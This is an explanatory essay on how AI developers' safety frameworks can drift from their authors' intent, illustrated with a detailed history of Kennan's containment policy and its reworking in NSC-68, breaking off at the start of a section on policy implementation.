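# How AI Safety Frameworks Drift from Their Authors' Intent During Implementation

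## What is an AI safety framework, and when has it drifted from its purpose?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. Developers use various names for these documents, such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" or "frontier safety framework". They concern severe harms, such as a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had one, and laws in the European Union and California referred to them.

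The companies keep rewriting these documents. Staff who took no part in the drafting apply them, and legislators borrow from them for their own purposes. Some of these changes are improvements, since the early frameworks were guesses about models that did not exist yet. But after enough people have revised and applied a policy, it can end up serving a purpose its authors never had or would have opposed. George Kennan, the American diplomat who in the 1940s proposed containing the Soviet Union, complained for decades that this had happened to containment. Telling improvement from drift requires knowing first what a framework contains.

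### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve documents. Most start from capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for example, grades a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from low to critical. A model is rated medium if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known weapon. It is rated high if it gives meaningful help to an expert working on a new weapon, or to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known one, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

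The developer runs evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, usually before release and often during training too. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's restrictions. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users, limit what customers can get out of it.

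A framework should also specify who reads the test results, who makes the decision and who checks it. Many give little detail on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found it generally unclear who had the final say or a veto. Some frameworks lack other parts too. METR found that all twelve documents included deployment safeguards, but only nine included capability thresholds, nine a condition for halting release, and eight a condition for halting development.

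### One if-then commitment, step by step

An if-then commitment connects these parts. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, broke one such commitment down into its components in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

The worry in this example is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky set the threshold (called a "tripwire" in that paper) at a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the notes, this person would probably have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

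Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

The decisive test of whether a model has crossed the threshold would be to give novices money, equipment and the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for the future model over chat and see where the novices get stuck. Most tests in 2024 were much cheaper, often just written questions on chemistry and biology.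 A low score on these is reassuring, because a model that does badly on easy questions would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommended that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

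Applying an if-then commitment requires many judgement calls. Someone has to decide how hard to push the model in testing, how close counts as "near", and when the safeguards are good enough. A later team could decide all of these differently without changing the commitment's wording.

Karnofsky gave several reasons for such commitments. People could accept one whether they expected dangerous models soon or never, companies could plan their hiring and security around it, and regulators would eventually inherit something that others had already tried out. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping", and Karnofsky thought many of the tests and safeguards of the day could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. He suggested an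 escape clause that would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if a competitor that did not keep them was close to building more capable models than the developer's own. His suggestion is evidence against critics who treat every use of such a clause as a betrayal of the original idea.

### From one policy to twelve

The UK asked leading developers to publish their safety policies around the time of its AI summit in November 2023. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* warned that some of the measures it listed might prove infeasible or undesirable. By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in publishing frameworks.

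At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and state what the company would do if it reached one. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They said their approaches might change, and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them.

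Four more companies joined later. The number of developers with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

### Drift, adaptation and their neighbours

Drift is a change in a policy's wording, interpretation or practice that departs from the policy's stated purpose. Adaptation is a change that serves that purpose better in light of new facts. A company that replaces its biology test because the old one was too easy to game has adapted its policy, even if the new test is completely different. Tightening a safeguard can be drift, and relaxing one can be adaptation if the evidence shows that the threat is smaller than the authors feared.

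Some of the changes people complain about are repeals or violations rather than drift. A developer that announces it is dropping a commitment has repealed it. The decision may be bad, but everyone can see what the policy now is. A developer violates a rule if it releases a model without the required safeguards while the rule still stands and everyone reads it the same way.

A developer can also fail to put a policy fully in place, which is different from drifting away from a working one. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework as of December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Cohere had signed the Seoul promise on halting release and development, but METR found no condition for halting either in the framework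 Cohere published.

Violation and drift are not always distinct. If a company keeps breaking a rule and nobody objects, its staff may come to think the rule allows what they are doing, and by then the practice has drifted.

Change also comes in different forms, and three of them have names that will recur:

- Hardening turns a provisional or qualified idea into a fixed rule, number or budget line that outlives its reasons. Karnofsky's 10 percent came with a "for instance" attached. If regulators were still enforcing it a decade later, with nobody able to say why 10, the number would have hardened.
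- Mutation is a change of meaning under an unchanged name. Kennan's complaint was of this sort: Washington kept the word "containment" and, as he saw it, made a mainly political idea into a military one.
- Loosening reduces the force or scope of a commitment, as when "we will pause" becomes "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found discretionary phrases like this in most frameworks, often at the points that matter most.

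Hardening is always a fault, because by definition it involves losing the reasons. "Loosening" and "mutation" only describe a change, which may or may not be drift.

### What political scientists mean by drift

Political scientists use "policy drift" in a different sense, which can confuse people who read both literatures. The usage goes back to Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, where drift means that a policy's effects change although its structure stays much the same. His leading example is a 1974 American law on employee benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and then needed only to stop Congress from amending the clause, which repeatedly hindered the states' efforts to extend health coverage. *The Political Effects of Policy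 Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) later narrowed the definition to cases where the outcome shifts because the world has changed, while the formal rules and their interpretation stay the same. The clearest example is a minimum wage that nobody adjusts for inflation.

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, lists drift as one of four types of gradual change. The first three columns below follow that work, and the last gives an invented parallel.

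| Type | What happens | Their example | In a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Markets eroding state-controlled institutions in China and Cuba | A law's thresholds take the place of the company's own |
| Layering | New rules join the old and alter how they work | A voucher option in an existing school system | The company adds an escape clause to an intact promise to pause |
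| Drift | The rules stay and their effect changes with the surroundings | Japan's ruling party leaving parliamentary seats unadjusted as voters moved to cities | A test written for chatbots stays in force as customers switch to autonomous agents |
| Conversion | The rules stay and people put them to new uses | The YMCA's move from a religious mission to a community one | The company keeps its risk tests but uses them mainly to sell the product |

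In this report, a framework drifts when it changes in a way that its purpose does not justify. Political scientists would usually call such a change conversion, layering or ordinary revision. Drift in their sense, where a policy stays the same while circumstances change, still matters because an unchanged framework can also fail its purpose. For example, new attack techniques can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model has not improved.

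Both schemes also predict where each type of change will occur, based on how much room people have to reinterpret a rule and how hard it is to formally rewrite. Company frameworks leave plenty of room for reinterpretation, and companies can usually rewrite their own. Under these conditions, Hacker expects open revision, whereas Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion. Revision has been common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Conversion may be common too, but it doesn't produce a new version, so it wouldn't appear in this list.

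### Whose intent?

To say that a framework has drifted, we need a fixed point to compare it with, and the obvious candidate is the authors' intent, though it is less stable than it sounds. We use "authors' intent" to mean the purpose and limits that the drafters stated in the policy itself and in their other writings at the time.

Policies have several authors, who may not have wanted the same thing. METR and Karnofsky developed the general idea, company staff wrote the documents, and boards approved them. Even with a single author, whether a policy still serves its purpose can depend on how broadly one describes that purpose. Mahoney and Thelen retell how Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions into Social Security, the American pension system, partly to stop populist politicians from expanding it recklessly. Long after the populists had gone, the same contributions protected the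 system from conservatives who wanted to cut it. This later use served Roosevelt's purpose very well if he meant to protect pensions from passing majorities, but had little to do with it if he meant to restrain populists.

The texts are ambiguous, too. Mahoney and Thelen argue that no rule can be precise enough to cover every situation, and that the people who apply a rule often didn't design it. They cite the US commission that Congress set up in 1964 to police discrimination at work. Congress made it weak more or less on purpose, but officials, civil rights groups and the courts built it into one of the strongest regimes of its kind in the world. People applying a framework that promises "appropriate" measures against "severe" risks could similarly make it stronger or weaker.

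Authors also reinterpret their own intentions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Karnofsky described what he and METR had wanted in 2023. One goal, he wrote, was to make developers hurry to build safeguards, and the commitments did not have to be ironclad for this as long as missing them would be embarrassing. He said this was his own view of the goals, not METR's. The original intent was relevant because Anthropic had just replaced its policy with a looser one. Some readers did not accept his account. In the comments on LessWrong, one recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. That reader granted that Karnofsky himself had been consistent, but another disputed this, pointing to his paper on if-then commitments.

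Both sides can cite that paper, which defines the commitment with a "must" and a promise to delay, but also calls the whole exercise a prototype and offers the escape clause. It is probably fairest to give most weight to what the drafters wrote at the time, and to treat later recollections as evidence from people who may have a stake in the answer. Where the drafters wanted different things, one should say so and not choose between them.

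### Five questions to ask of a change

Five questions help to sort one case from another:

1. What did the authors say the policy was for?
2. Did the words, the reading or the practice change?
3. Does the changed policy still serve that purpose under the new facts?
4. Who decided, and could the authors object?
5. Did the people who made the change state it and give reasons?

A hypothetical company makes this commitment: "If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying, and failing, to get that help from it." The drafters explain in a note that they want to keep such help away from ordinary users, and that 200 hours is a first guess. Two years later, the sentence reads "we will not release it until it has passed appropriate testing." In practice, the company's own staff run an automated attack program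 for a day.

The note makes the purpose clear enough, and both the words and the practice have changed. One part of the new rule may still serve that purpose while the other does not. If the program really does find more weaknesses in a day than people used to find in 200 hours, dropping the required number of hours is adaptation, and the drafters had practically asked for it. But a faster program is no reason to stop using outsiders, whom the drafters wanted because they had no stake in the launch date. Unless the company has some other argument, removing them is drift, and it also loosens the rule.

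Now suppose that the head of product made the change after most of the drafters had left, and that nobody consulted the one who remained. A good change would still be good, but the person best placed to explain why the testers were outsiders never got the chance. Suppose also that the company's notice of the revision mentions the automated program but not the outside team. A reader who relied on the notice would learn only about the part of the change that is easy to defend. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

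The company could also have gone wrong by changing nothing. If it had kept the 200 hours on principle while attackers moved on to automated tools, the drafters' first guess would have become a routine followed for its own sake, which Hacker would call drift.

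## How did containment become NSC-68, and was its meaning lost?

Unlike the drafters in that example, who left a note explaining what their 200 hours were for, George Kennan left no such note when he introduced the word "containment" to the public in 1947. Less than three years later, his successor at the State Department, Paul Nitze, used the word for a programme that led to a tripling of American military spending. Kennan thought Washington had turned his idea into something else, while Nitze thought he had reaffirmed and updated it. The government has since declassified the main papers, so readers can check both men's claims against what they wrote at the time.

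### Kennan's idea in public

In February 1946, Kennan sent Washington the analysis of Soviet policy now called the Long Telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, where he was serving. He argued that the Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship, so friendly gestures would not win them over. He also thought they were in no hurry, disliked large risks and usually backed off when they met firm resistance. Much of the remedy he proposed was domestic, because he thought communists would find little to exploit in healthy and confident Western societies.

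Kennan developed the argument in "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", which appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947 under the signature "X". The article called for patient, long-term containment of Russian expansion, and predicted that the Soviet Union would eventually break up or mellow if it kept being frustrated. Most of the later trouble came from a passage saying that the United States should apply "counter-force" at shifting geographical and political points, following the Soviets wherever they moved. Kennan didn't explain whether counter-force meant armies, loans or propaganda, or whether some of these points mattered more than others.

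The article's timing encouraged a broad reading. In March 1947, after Britain said it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, President Truman had offered help to countries facing aggression or intimidation. When the press worked out that "X" was a senior official, many readers took the article as the theory behind this policy, known as the Truman Doctrine.

Walter Lippmann, the best-known American columnist of the day, replied in a series of articles republished that year as *The Cold War*. He assumed that counter-force was largely military. On that reading, the United States would have to meet the Russians at times and places of their choosing all around Eurasia, with the help of weak and unreliable clients. Lippmann called this a "strategic monstrosity" and proposed negotiating the withdrawal of both sides' armies from the middle of Europe. Kennan agreed with much of Lippmann's argument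 and was dismayed that the policy under attack was attributed to him. In the spring of 1948 he explained this in a long letter to Lippmann, but never sent it. His superior, George Marshall, did not want planners arguing in public.

### Kennan's idea inside the government

By then Kennan was running the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that Marshall had set up in the State Department in May 1947. Its papers are a better guide to what he meant than the article, because he wrote them for people who would act on them. The *Review of Current Trends*, which Kennan wrote in early 1948, opens with Britain and Western Europe and treats the relations among these countries as a political problem that governments would have to solve step by step over many years. In Asia, Kennan wanted to identify the few places that were vital to American security, and he expected Japan and the Philippines to be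 the most important. He explained the general principle in a lecture at the National War College that September. Of the five regions of the world that could produce modern military power on a large scale, only the Soviet Union was in hostile hands, and the task was to keep it that way.

NSC 20/4, a paper by the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, was the closest thing to an official statement of containment in these years. Nitze and Drew (1994), in *NSC-68*, reprint it with the later documents and a lecture that Nitze gave in 1993. The paper resulted from a budget dispute. In May 1948, Truman capped the next year's military budget at $15 billion, assuming that the country did not need to prepare for war with the Soviet Union. The Soviets blockaded Berlin a month later, and James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, asked for a formal statement of the risks and objectives.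 Kennan's staff supplied most of the material, including the State Department's *United States Objectives with Respect to Russia* (1948), and Truman approved the result that November.

NSC 20/4 set two general objectives: to reduce Soviet power until it no longer threatened other countries' peace and independence, and to change how the Soviet government behaved abroad. The United States would pursue both by methods short of war. It would need military readiness that it could maintain "as long as necessary", a strong economy, and stable friendly countries, which it would help to strengthen. NSC 20/4 judged that Soviet leaders were probably not planning a deliberate attack. It also listed "excessive armament", along with inadequate armament, among the things that could weaken the United States.

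According to NSC 20/4, the Soviet leaders' ultimate objective was to dominate the world, and their army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. Unlike Kennan's lecture, the paper didn't rank regions. Within about a week, Forrestal was citing its call for readiness in a request to raise the budget to $16.9 billion. Truman refused, but the request was an early sign that a military department could use a sentence from one of Kennan's papers to justify more spending.

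### Nitze's review

In September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, up to three years earlier than most American estimates. The Chinese communists were completing their victory around the same time. Nitze, Kennan's deputy, took over the planning staff on 1 January 1950, while Kennan stayed for a time as an adviser to the department. On 31 January, Truman ordered the secretaries of state and defence to re-examine the country's objectives in peace and war in light of the Soviet bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb.

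Nitze led the joint group that wrote NSC-68. It met on 8 February, had a draft within about two weeks, and delivered the report on 7 April.

The case for rearmament started from intelligence estimates that the Soviets would have between 10 and 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and 200 in mid-1954. The drafters assumed that about half of the 200 would miss their targets or never arrive, and judged that the remaining 100 would seriously damage the United States. Once the Soviets could do that, an American threat to answer a conventional attack in Europe with atomic bombs would be much less credible. Each time the Soviets applied pressure, the United States would have to choose between giving way and starting a war of annihilation. To avoid this choice, it would need conventional forces and would have to start building them at once.

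The group compared four options: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, attacking the Soviet Union first, and rapidly building up political, economic and military strength. It rejected preventive war on moral and practical grounds and chose the build-up.

The drafters wrote NSC-68 to persuade. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, its dramatic tone followed advice from the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, and from Robert Lovett, a former senior official. Acheson later wrote that the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision it could carry out. In his 1993 lecture, Nitze denied that the paper was advocacy for the public and said the drafters had wanted to give the president a thorough assessment. But Nitze and Drew also record him saying during the drafting that the group needed "a gospel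 which lends itself to preaching". *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, reports that he hoped Truman would declassify the paper to build support for more defence spending. Nitze's denial is weak evidence because it came 43 years later, and Kennan's recollections call for the same caution.

### What each man wanted

The table compares the two positions. The first column draws on Kennan's article, staff papers and lecture, and on NSC 20/4, because no single source covers everything.

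| | Kennan, 1946 to 1949 | NSC-68, April 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Communists gain control of Western Europe or Japan by political means | The same, plus a Soviet capacity for surprise atomic attack by about 1954 |
| Main means | Economic aid, diplomacy, propaganda and covert action, with military force in reserve | All of these, behind a much larger "military shield" |
| Regions | A few industrial centres come first | No ranking, though Europe gets the most attention |
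| Pace | A steady effort that the country can keep up for as long as necessary | A rapid build-up over four or five years, then a sustained effort |
| Cost | Too much armament is a danger, as is too little | The budget comes second to national survival |
| Negotiation | Explore a settlement in Germany, including the withdrawal of troops | Stay ready to talk, but build up strength first |

NSC-68 differed most sharply from Kennan on which regions mattered. Discussing the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, it conceded that the country's material resources were already at Moscow's disposal, but argued that the loss was still enormous in terms of values. It concluded that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Kennan's list of five vital regions is of no use under that rule, because every place is vital.

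Containment and NSC-68 overlap more in their means than is usually assumed. Only two of the eleven elements in NSC-68's proposed programme are increases in military spending and military aid. The others include economic assistance, psychological warfare, covert action, civil defence and higher taxes. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American foreign policy group that recommends NSC-68 as a model for the present, praises it for combining military, economic and ideological competition. The text supports that praise, but the spending that followed was much less balanced.

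### The money

Louis Johnson, who followed Forrestal as secretary of defence, had promised Truman to hold the military budget to $13 billion. In Nitze's account, Johnson saw the review as a plot by the State Department and the armed services to exceed that limit, and ordered all contacts between them to go through his office. When Nitze's group tried to brief him on 22 March, he refused to sit through the briefing. The generals and admirals had grown so used to the limit that at first they asked for only a few more air groups, ships and divisions. Nitze said an increase of more than $5 billion was "beyond their imaginations".

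Nitze estimated the cost at about $40 billion a year for four to five years. He discussed it with Leon Keyserling, the acting head of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, who would have preferred to spend the money on civilian programmes but thought the economy could bear the cost. None of this went into the report. Acheson had decided that the government should settle its policy first and deal with implementation separately.

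Leaving out a cost estimate was understandable. The government was already arguing over a defence budget of $13 billion, and a figure of $40 billion might have ended the discussion before anyone had considered the threat. But Truman therefore received the policy without its largest consequence, the cost. He noticed the omission, and on 12 April he sent the report to the NSC, asked what programmes it implied and what they would cost, and brought the budget director and the economic advisers into the review.

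The review then stalled. A committee first met on 2 May and set itself a deadline of 1 August. The National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs* contains only a first approximation of the costs, because some departments had not submitted their figures. Several officials opposed the scale of spending that NSC-68 seemed to require, and by June Nitze had nearly given up. On 25 June, North Korea invaded South Korea.

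The costing resumed under very different conditions, and four more papers followed before the end of the year:

- NSC-68/1 (21 September) put the whole programme at $35.3 billion for the 1951 fiscal year, which had begun in July 1950, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953.
- NSC-68/2 (30 September) recorded Truman's approval of the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy for the next four or five years. He put off a decision on the costs.
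- NSC-68/3 (8 December) came after China had entered the war. The Defense Department now wanted by June 1952 the forces it had planned for 1954.
- NSC-68/4 (14 December) recorded Truman's approval of these programmes as a "working guide", with an order to look for ways to go faster still.

The cost table in NSC-68/3 covers foreign aid, information, civil defence, stockpiling and internal security, but the line for the American armed forces is blank, with a note that the Defense Department would supply the numbers. Nitze and Drew explain that the department had still not produced new estimates when Truman approved the programme six days later. He therefore approved both the policy in September and the forces in December without a settled cost. The money came through separate requests to Congress, including one for an extra $16.8 billion after the Chinese attack, and the 1951 defence budget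 eventually reached $48.2 billion.

How large the increase was depends on the starting figure, and the sources use several:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $5 billion to $7 billion | What Truman said he wanted to spend on defence during the 1948 election campaign |
| $15 billion | Truman's cap on the military budget for fiscal 1950, set in May 1948 |
| $13 billion | Johnson's promised ceiling, as Nitze remembered it in 1993 |
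| $13.5 billion | The same ceiling in Drew's introduction, and the original White House request for fiscal 1951 |
| 6 to 7 percent of national product | The military budget as NSC-68 describes it, or about $15 billion to $18 billion |
| $40 billion a year | Nitze's private estimate of what NSC-68 would require |
| $35.3 billion | All the programmes in NSC-68/1 for fiscal 1951, civilian ones included |
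| $48.2 billion | The final defence budget for fiscal 1951 |

The annual defence budget rose from $13.5 billion to $48.2 billion, an increase of about 257 percent. This is the fairest comparison because both figures cover a single year, but it still overstates what NSC-68 alone added, since the second figure includes the cost of fighting in Korea. As a share of the economy, military spending nearly tripled, from about 5 percent in 1950 to 14.2 percent in 1953.

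The balance between programmes also shifted. NSC-68/3 proposed $233 million for information work and educational exchange in fiscal 1951, roughly half a percent of that year's defence budget. It proposed $8.7 billion for foreign aid, but its table lists military and economic aid together.

Officials also had to decide what the wording of NSC-68 required. According to the State Department (1950) record of a meeting on 22 August, the first item was what "utmost urgency" meant for the timing and size of the programme. In NSC-68/1, the Defense Department dealt with a harder phrase, the original report's call for enough power to defeat Soviet-directed aggression "of a limited or total character". The department admitted that the proposed forces could not do this if it meant defeating such attacks anywhere in the world without going to war with Russia itself, so it proceeded on an easier interpretation.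 An "adequate defense" of the important areas became a "reasonable initial defense", and the base for mobilising became a "minimum" one. The people carrying out NSC-68 had begun to narrow its aims before the president approved it, even as its cost was rising.

### Objections at the time

Charles Bohlen, who like Kennan was a diplomat with long experience of Moscow, also disagreed with the report. He argued that the Soviet leaders wanted above all to stay in power at home, then to keep control of their satellites, and only after that to spread communism further. He and Kennan thought the drafts exaggerated the third aim. Nitze recalled in his lecture that he had changed the wording to reflect their ranking but never satisfied them.

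The final text of NSC-68 lists the Kremlin's aims in Bohlen's order, with power in the Soviet Union first and control of the satellites second. But the next sentence attributes to the Soviet leaders the view that securing these aims "requires the dynamic extension of their authority". This turns expansion from a third priority into a condition of the first two, so Bohlen's ranking loses its practical effect.

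Thompson told Acheson in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* that he agreed with most of the analysis but that the conclusions did not seem to follow from it. He also doubted that the country needed to spend much more. Willard Thorp, the State Department's senior economist, disputed the claim that the Soviet Union was steadily closing the economic gap with the United States. He thought the evidence showed that the gap was widening, and he suspected that much of what the drafters counted as Soviet investment in war industry had gone into housing. Some of NSC-68's own figures support him. The report puts the Soviet national product at $65 billion, against $250 billion for the United States, and Soviet steel output at about a quarter of the American level.

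William Schaub of the Bureau of the Budget went further, arguing that the United States was well ahead in air power, naval power, atomic weapons and economic strength, and that NSC-68 neglected economic and social change as a source of conflict. His office existed to restrain spending, which is a reason to discount his conclusion slightly but little reason to doubt his comparisons.

The military estimates were also flawed. The Central Intelligence Agency credited the Soviets with some 175 combat-capable divisions. Nitze acknowledged in 1993 that intelligence analysts later found only a third of them at full strength. Another third were at half strength, and the rest were skeleton units waiting for recruits. Together they amounted to about half the force that 175 full divisions would have provided. The army was still large, but the drafters based their request for several years of emergency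 spending partly on such estimates.

Not all of these critics opposed rearmament. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a later memorandum in the NSC-68 review file, Bohlen accepted that the nature of the Soviet system gave the West a lasting reason to rearm. He disagreed with Nitze about what the Soviets intended, and therefore about how urgent the danger was and where it might appear.

### The case that Kennan's meaning was lost

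Kennan made the accusation at length in his memoirs, published in 1967, but took some of the blame. He admitted that the "X" article had serious faults. He had failed to make clear that he meant containing a political threat by political means, rather than a military threat by military means, and had not said that containment applied only to the regions that mattered most. Readers had therefore credited him with a doctrine he did not hold.

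The historian John Lewis Gaddis developed the charge into a scholarly argument in *Strategies of Containment* (1982). Working from the declassified papers, Gaddis argued that Kennan had wanted to defend selected strongpoints, whereas NSC-68 required the defence of a whole perimeter. Gaddis linked this shift to different assumptions about money. Kennan assumed that means were limited, so the United States had to choose which interests to defend. NSC-68 held that the economy could expand to pay for whatever was needed, and pointed out that American consumers had spent about a fifth more in 1944 than in 1939, even while the government was fighting a world war. If means can grow to match any threat, there is less need to choose, and in practice the adversary's moves determine which places matter.

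This is persuasive about the regions. Kennan set out his five centres in a 1948 lecture, so he wasn't inventing the distinction in 1967 to protect his reputation. But he gave the lecture to officers behind closed doors, so it is evidence of what he believed but not of what the public should have understood from the article.

### The case that Nitze kept to it

Nitze's main defence was that NSC-68 reaffirmed NSC 20/4, which is literally true. The conclusions of NSC-68 quote several pages of the earlier paper, including the warning against excessive armament, and declare its objectives still valid. The only major changes Nitze named were a much higher level of effort and more emphasis on America's own military strength in place of economic aid to allies.

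Kennan was complaining mostly about the change in means. Reaffirming the objectives doesn't settle whether the means have changed, and for Kennan the choice of means was a large part of the policy. NSC-68 quoted the line about excessive armament, but it also said that budgetary considerations would have to give way because national independence might be at stake. Someone could believe both, but the second leaves the first with little practical effect.

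Kennan's own language gives Nitze better support. "Counter-force" at shifting geographical points sounds military, and a careful reader like Lippmann took it that way within weeks. In the Long Telegram, Kennan had described Soviet power as highly sensitive to the logic of force. He saw in 1947 how people were misreading him, but waited 20 years to correct the record in a book. By 1967 the Vietnam War had also given him a strong reason to distance himself from military containment. Marshall's dislike of public argument explains part of the delay, but Kennan left the government in the early 1950s and wrote a great deal afterward.

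Kennan did not always limit himself to political means either. In March 1948, when the Communists seemed likely to win Italy's elections, he suggested that the Italian government might do better to outlaw the party. He accepted that this could lead to civil war and give the United States grounds to reoccupy military bases there. In July 1949 he proposed that American forces remove the Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, though he withdrew the paper almost at once. He had also promoted covert action in Eastern Europe, which NSC-68 proposed to intensify. This makes it hard to accept his later description of containment as simply political. It weakens his claim about priorities less, because he was proposing limited operations in particular places he considered important.

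The remaining argument is that the world had changed. NSC 20/4 had already predicted that the Soviets would be able to attack the United States with atomic weapons by 1955, but the Soviet bomb came early. In a February 1950 memorandum, Kennan argued that neither the bomb nor the fall of China had suddenly turned the Cold War against the United States, because both were foreseeable. On the bomb, Nitze's position seems stronger to me. A strategy that relied on American atomic weapons to protect Europe needed something else once the Soviets could retaliate with their own, and adding conventional troops was a reasonable response.

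The evidence from Korea is more ambiguous. NSC-68/1 stated that the invasion had amply demonstrated the Soviet willingness to use force, even at the risk of global war. The invasion did show that Moscow would back an attack by an ally, but it was also consistent with Bohlen's view that Soviet leaders would take opportunities abroad when the danger to their own regime looked small.

### What changed, and what changed it

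The five questions have different answers for different parts of the policy. The stated purpose hardly changed. In both 1948 and 1950, the aim was to frustrate Soviet expansion without a general war until the Soviet system changed. The word "containment" also stayed, but its interpretation changed, as did the practice, most visibly in the budget. Adding conventional forces for Europe was adaptation because it served the original purpose in light of new facts, although inflated estimates made the need look more urgent than it was. The rule that a defeat anywhere is a defeat everywhere was drift, because the Soviet bomb did not make every country equally important. If anything, a more dangerous opponent was a reason to choose more carefully where to resist. This change was also mutation, because the new meaning kept the old name.

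Kennan objected. Acheson and Truman heard him but preferred Nitze's view, as they were entitled to. The drafters explained their reasoning at length, but the government kept NSC-68 secret until 1975, so people without clearance who had read the "X" article could not compare the two.

Kennan's vagueness explains less of the shift from containment to NSC-68 than he later implied. It helps explain why the public and Congress accepted a global military policy as containment, but not what Nitze wrote, because Nitze had been Kennan's deputy, had access to his papers, and could ask him what he meant. Nitze and Acheson chose the new policy knowing that Kennan disagreed. If Kennan's article had been clearer, the change would have been easier to see but probably not much less likely.

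The Korean War did most to determine the size of the build-up. Truman had received NSC-68 in April 1950 but had not approved it when the war began, and several of his officials were resisting the cost. Within six months of the invasion, he had approved the policy and the forces and declared a national emergency. Benjamin Fordham, a political scientist, observes that accounts of the 1950 build-up nearly always centre on NSC-68, which makes it easy to credit the document with an increase that it had not brought about on its own. The document did provide a programme that could outlast the emergency. NSC-68/1 stated that the end of the fighting in Korea would not appreciably affect its estimates.

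The budget process contributed to the shift at both the start and the end. Johnson's ceiling was a clear case of hardening, because officers were still planning around $13 billion after the Soviet bomb had undermined the assumptions behind that figure. The ceiling ruled out a moderate increase that might have met the new threat without a new doctrine. Later, because Acheson had separated the policy from its price, nobody had to defend a particular sum against the analysis, and the eventual figure came from a series of wartime requests.

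Nitze's own complaint, made in 1993, was that the administration had relied heavily on deficit spending, which he had opposed and which he blamed for persistent inflation afterwards. NSC-68 had called for higher taxes and cuts in other federal spending, and he and Keyserling had judged $40 billion affordable provided the administration raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. The budget record doesn't support his complaint. Congress raised taxes in 1950 and 1951, and added a tax on excess profits. The federal budget was in surplus in fiscal 1951 and ran only modest deficits in the next two years.

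## Why do organisations change the policies they are given?

Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle NSC-68 first and deal with its implementation separately. Until about 1970, most scholars of government also treated policymaking and implementation as separate. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) describes a "classical" generation who assumed that officials would carry out a policy more or less automatically once someone with authority had announced it. The American social programmes of the 1960s undermined this view, and a second generation of researchers recorded how individual programmes had gone wrong. Sociologists had been studying similar problems inside organisations since the 1940s. These two groups, along with a few economists, offer about nine explanations of why a policy changes after its authors hand it over, most of which do not require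 anyone to act in bad faith.

### Seventy approvals in Oakland

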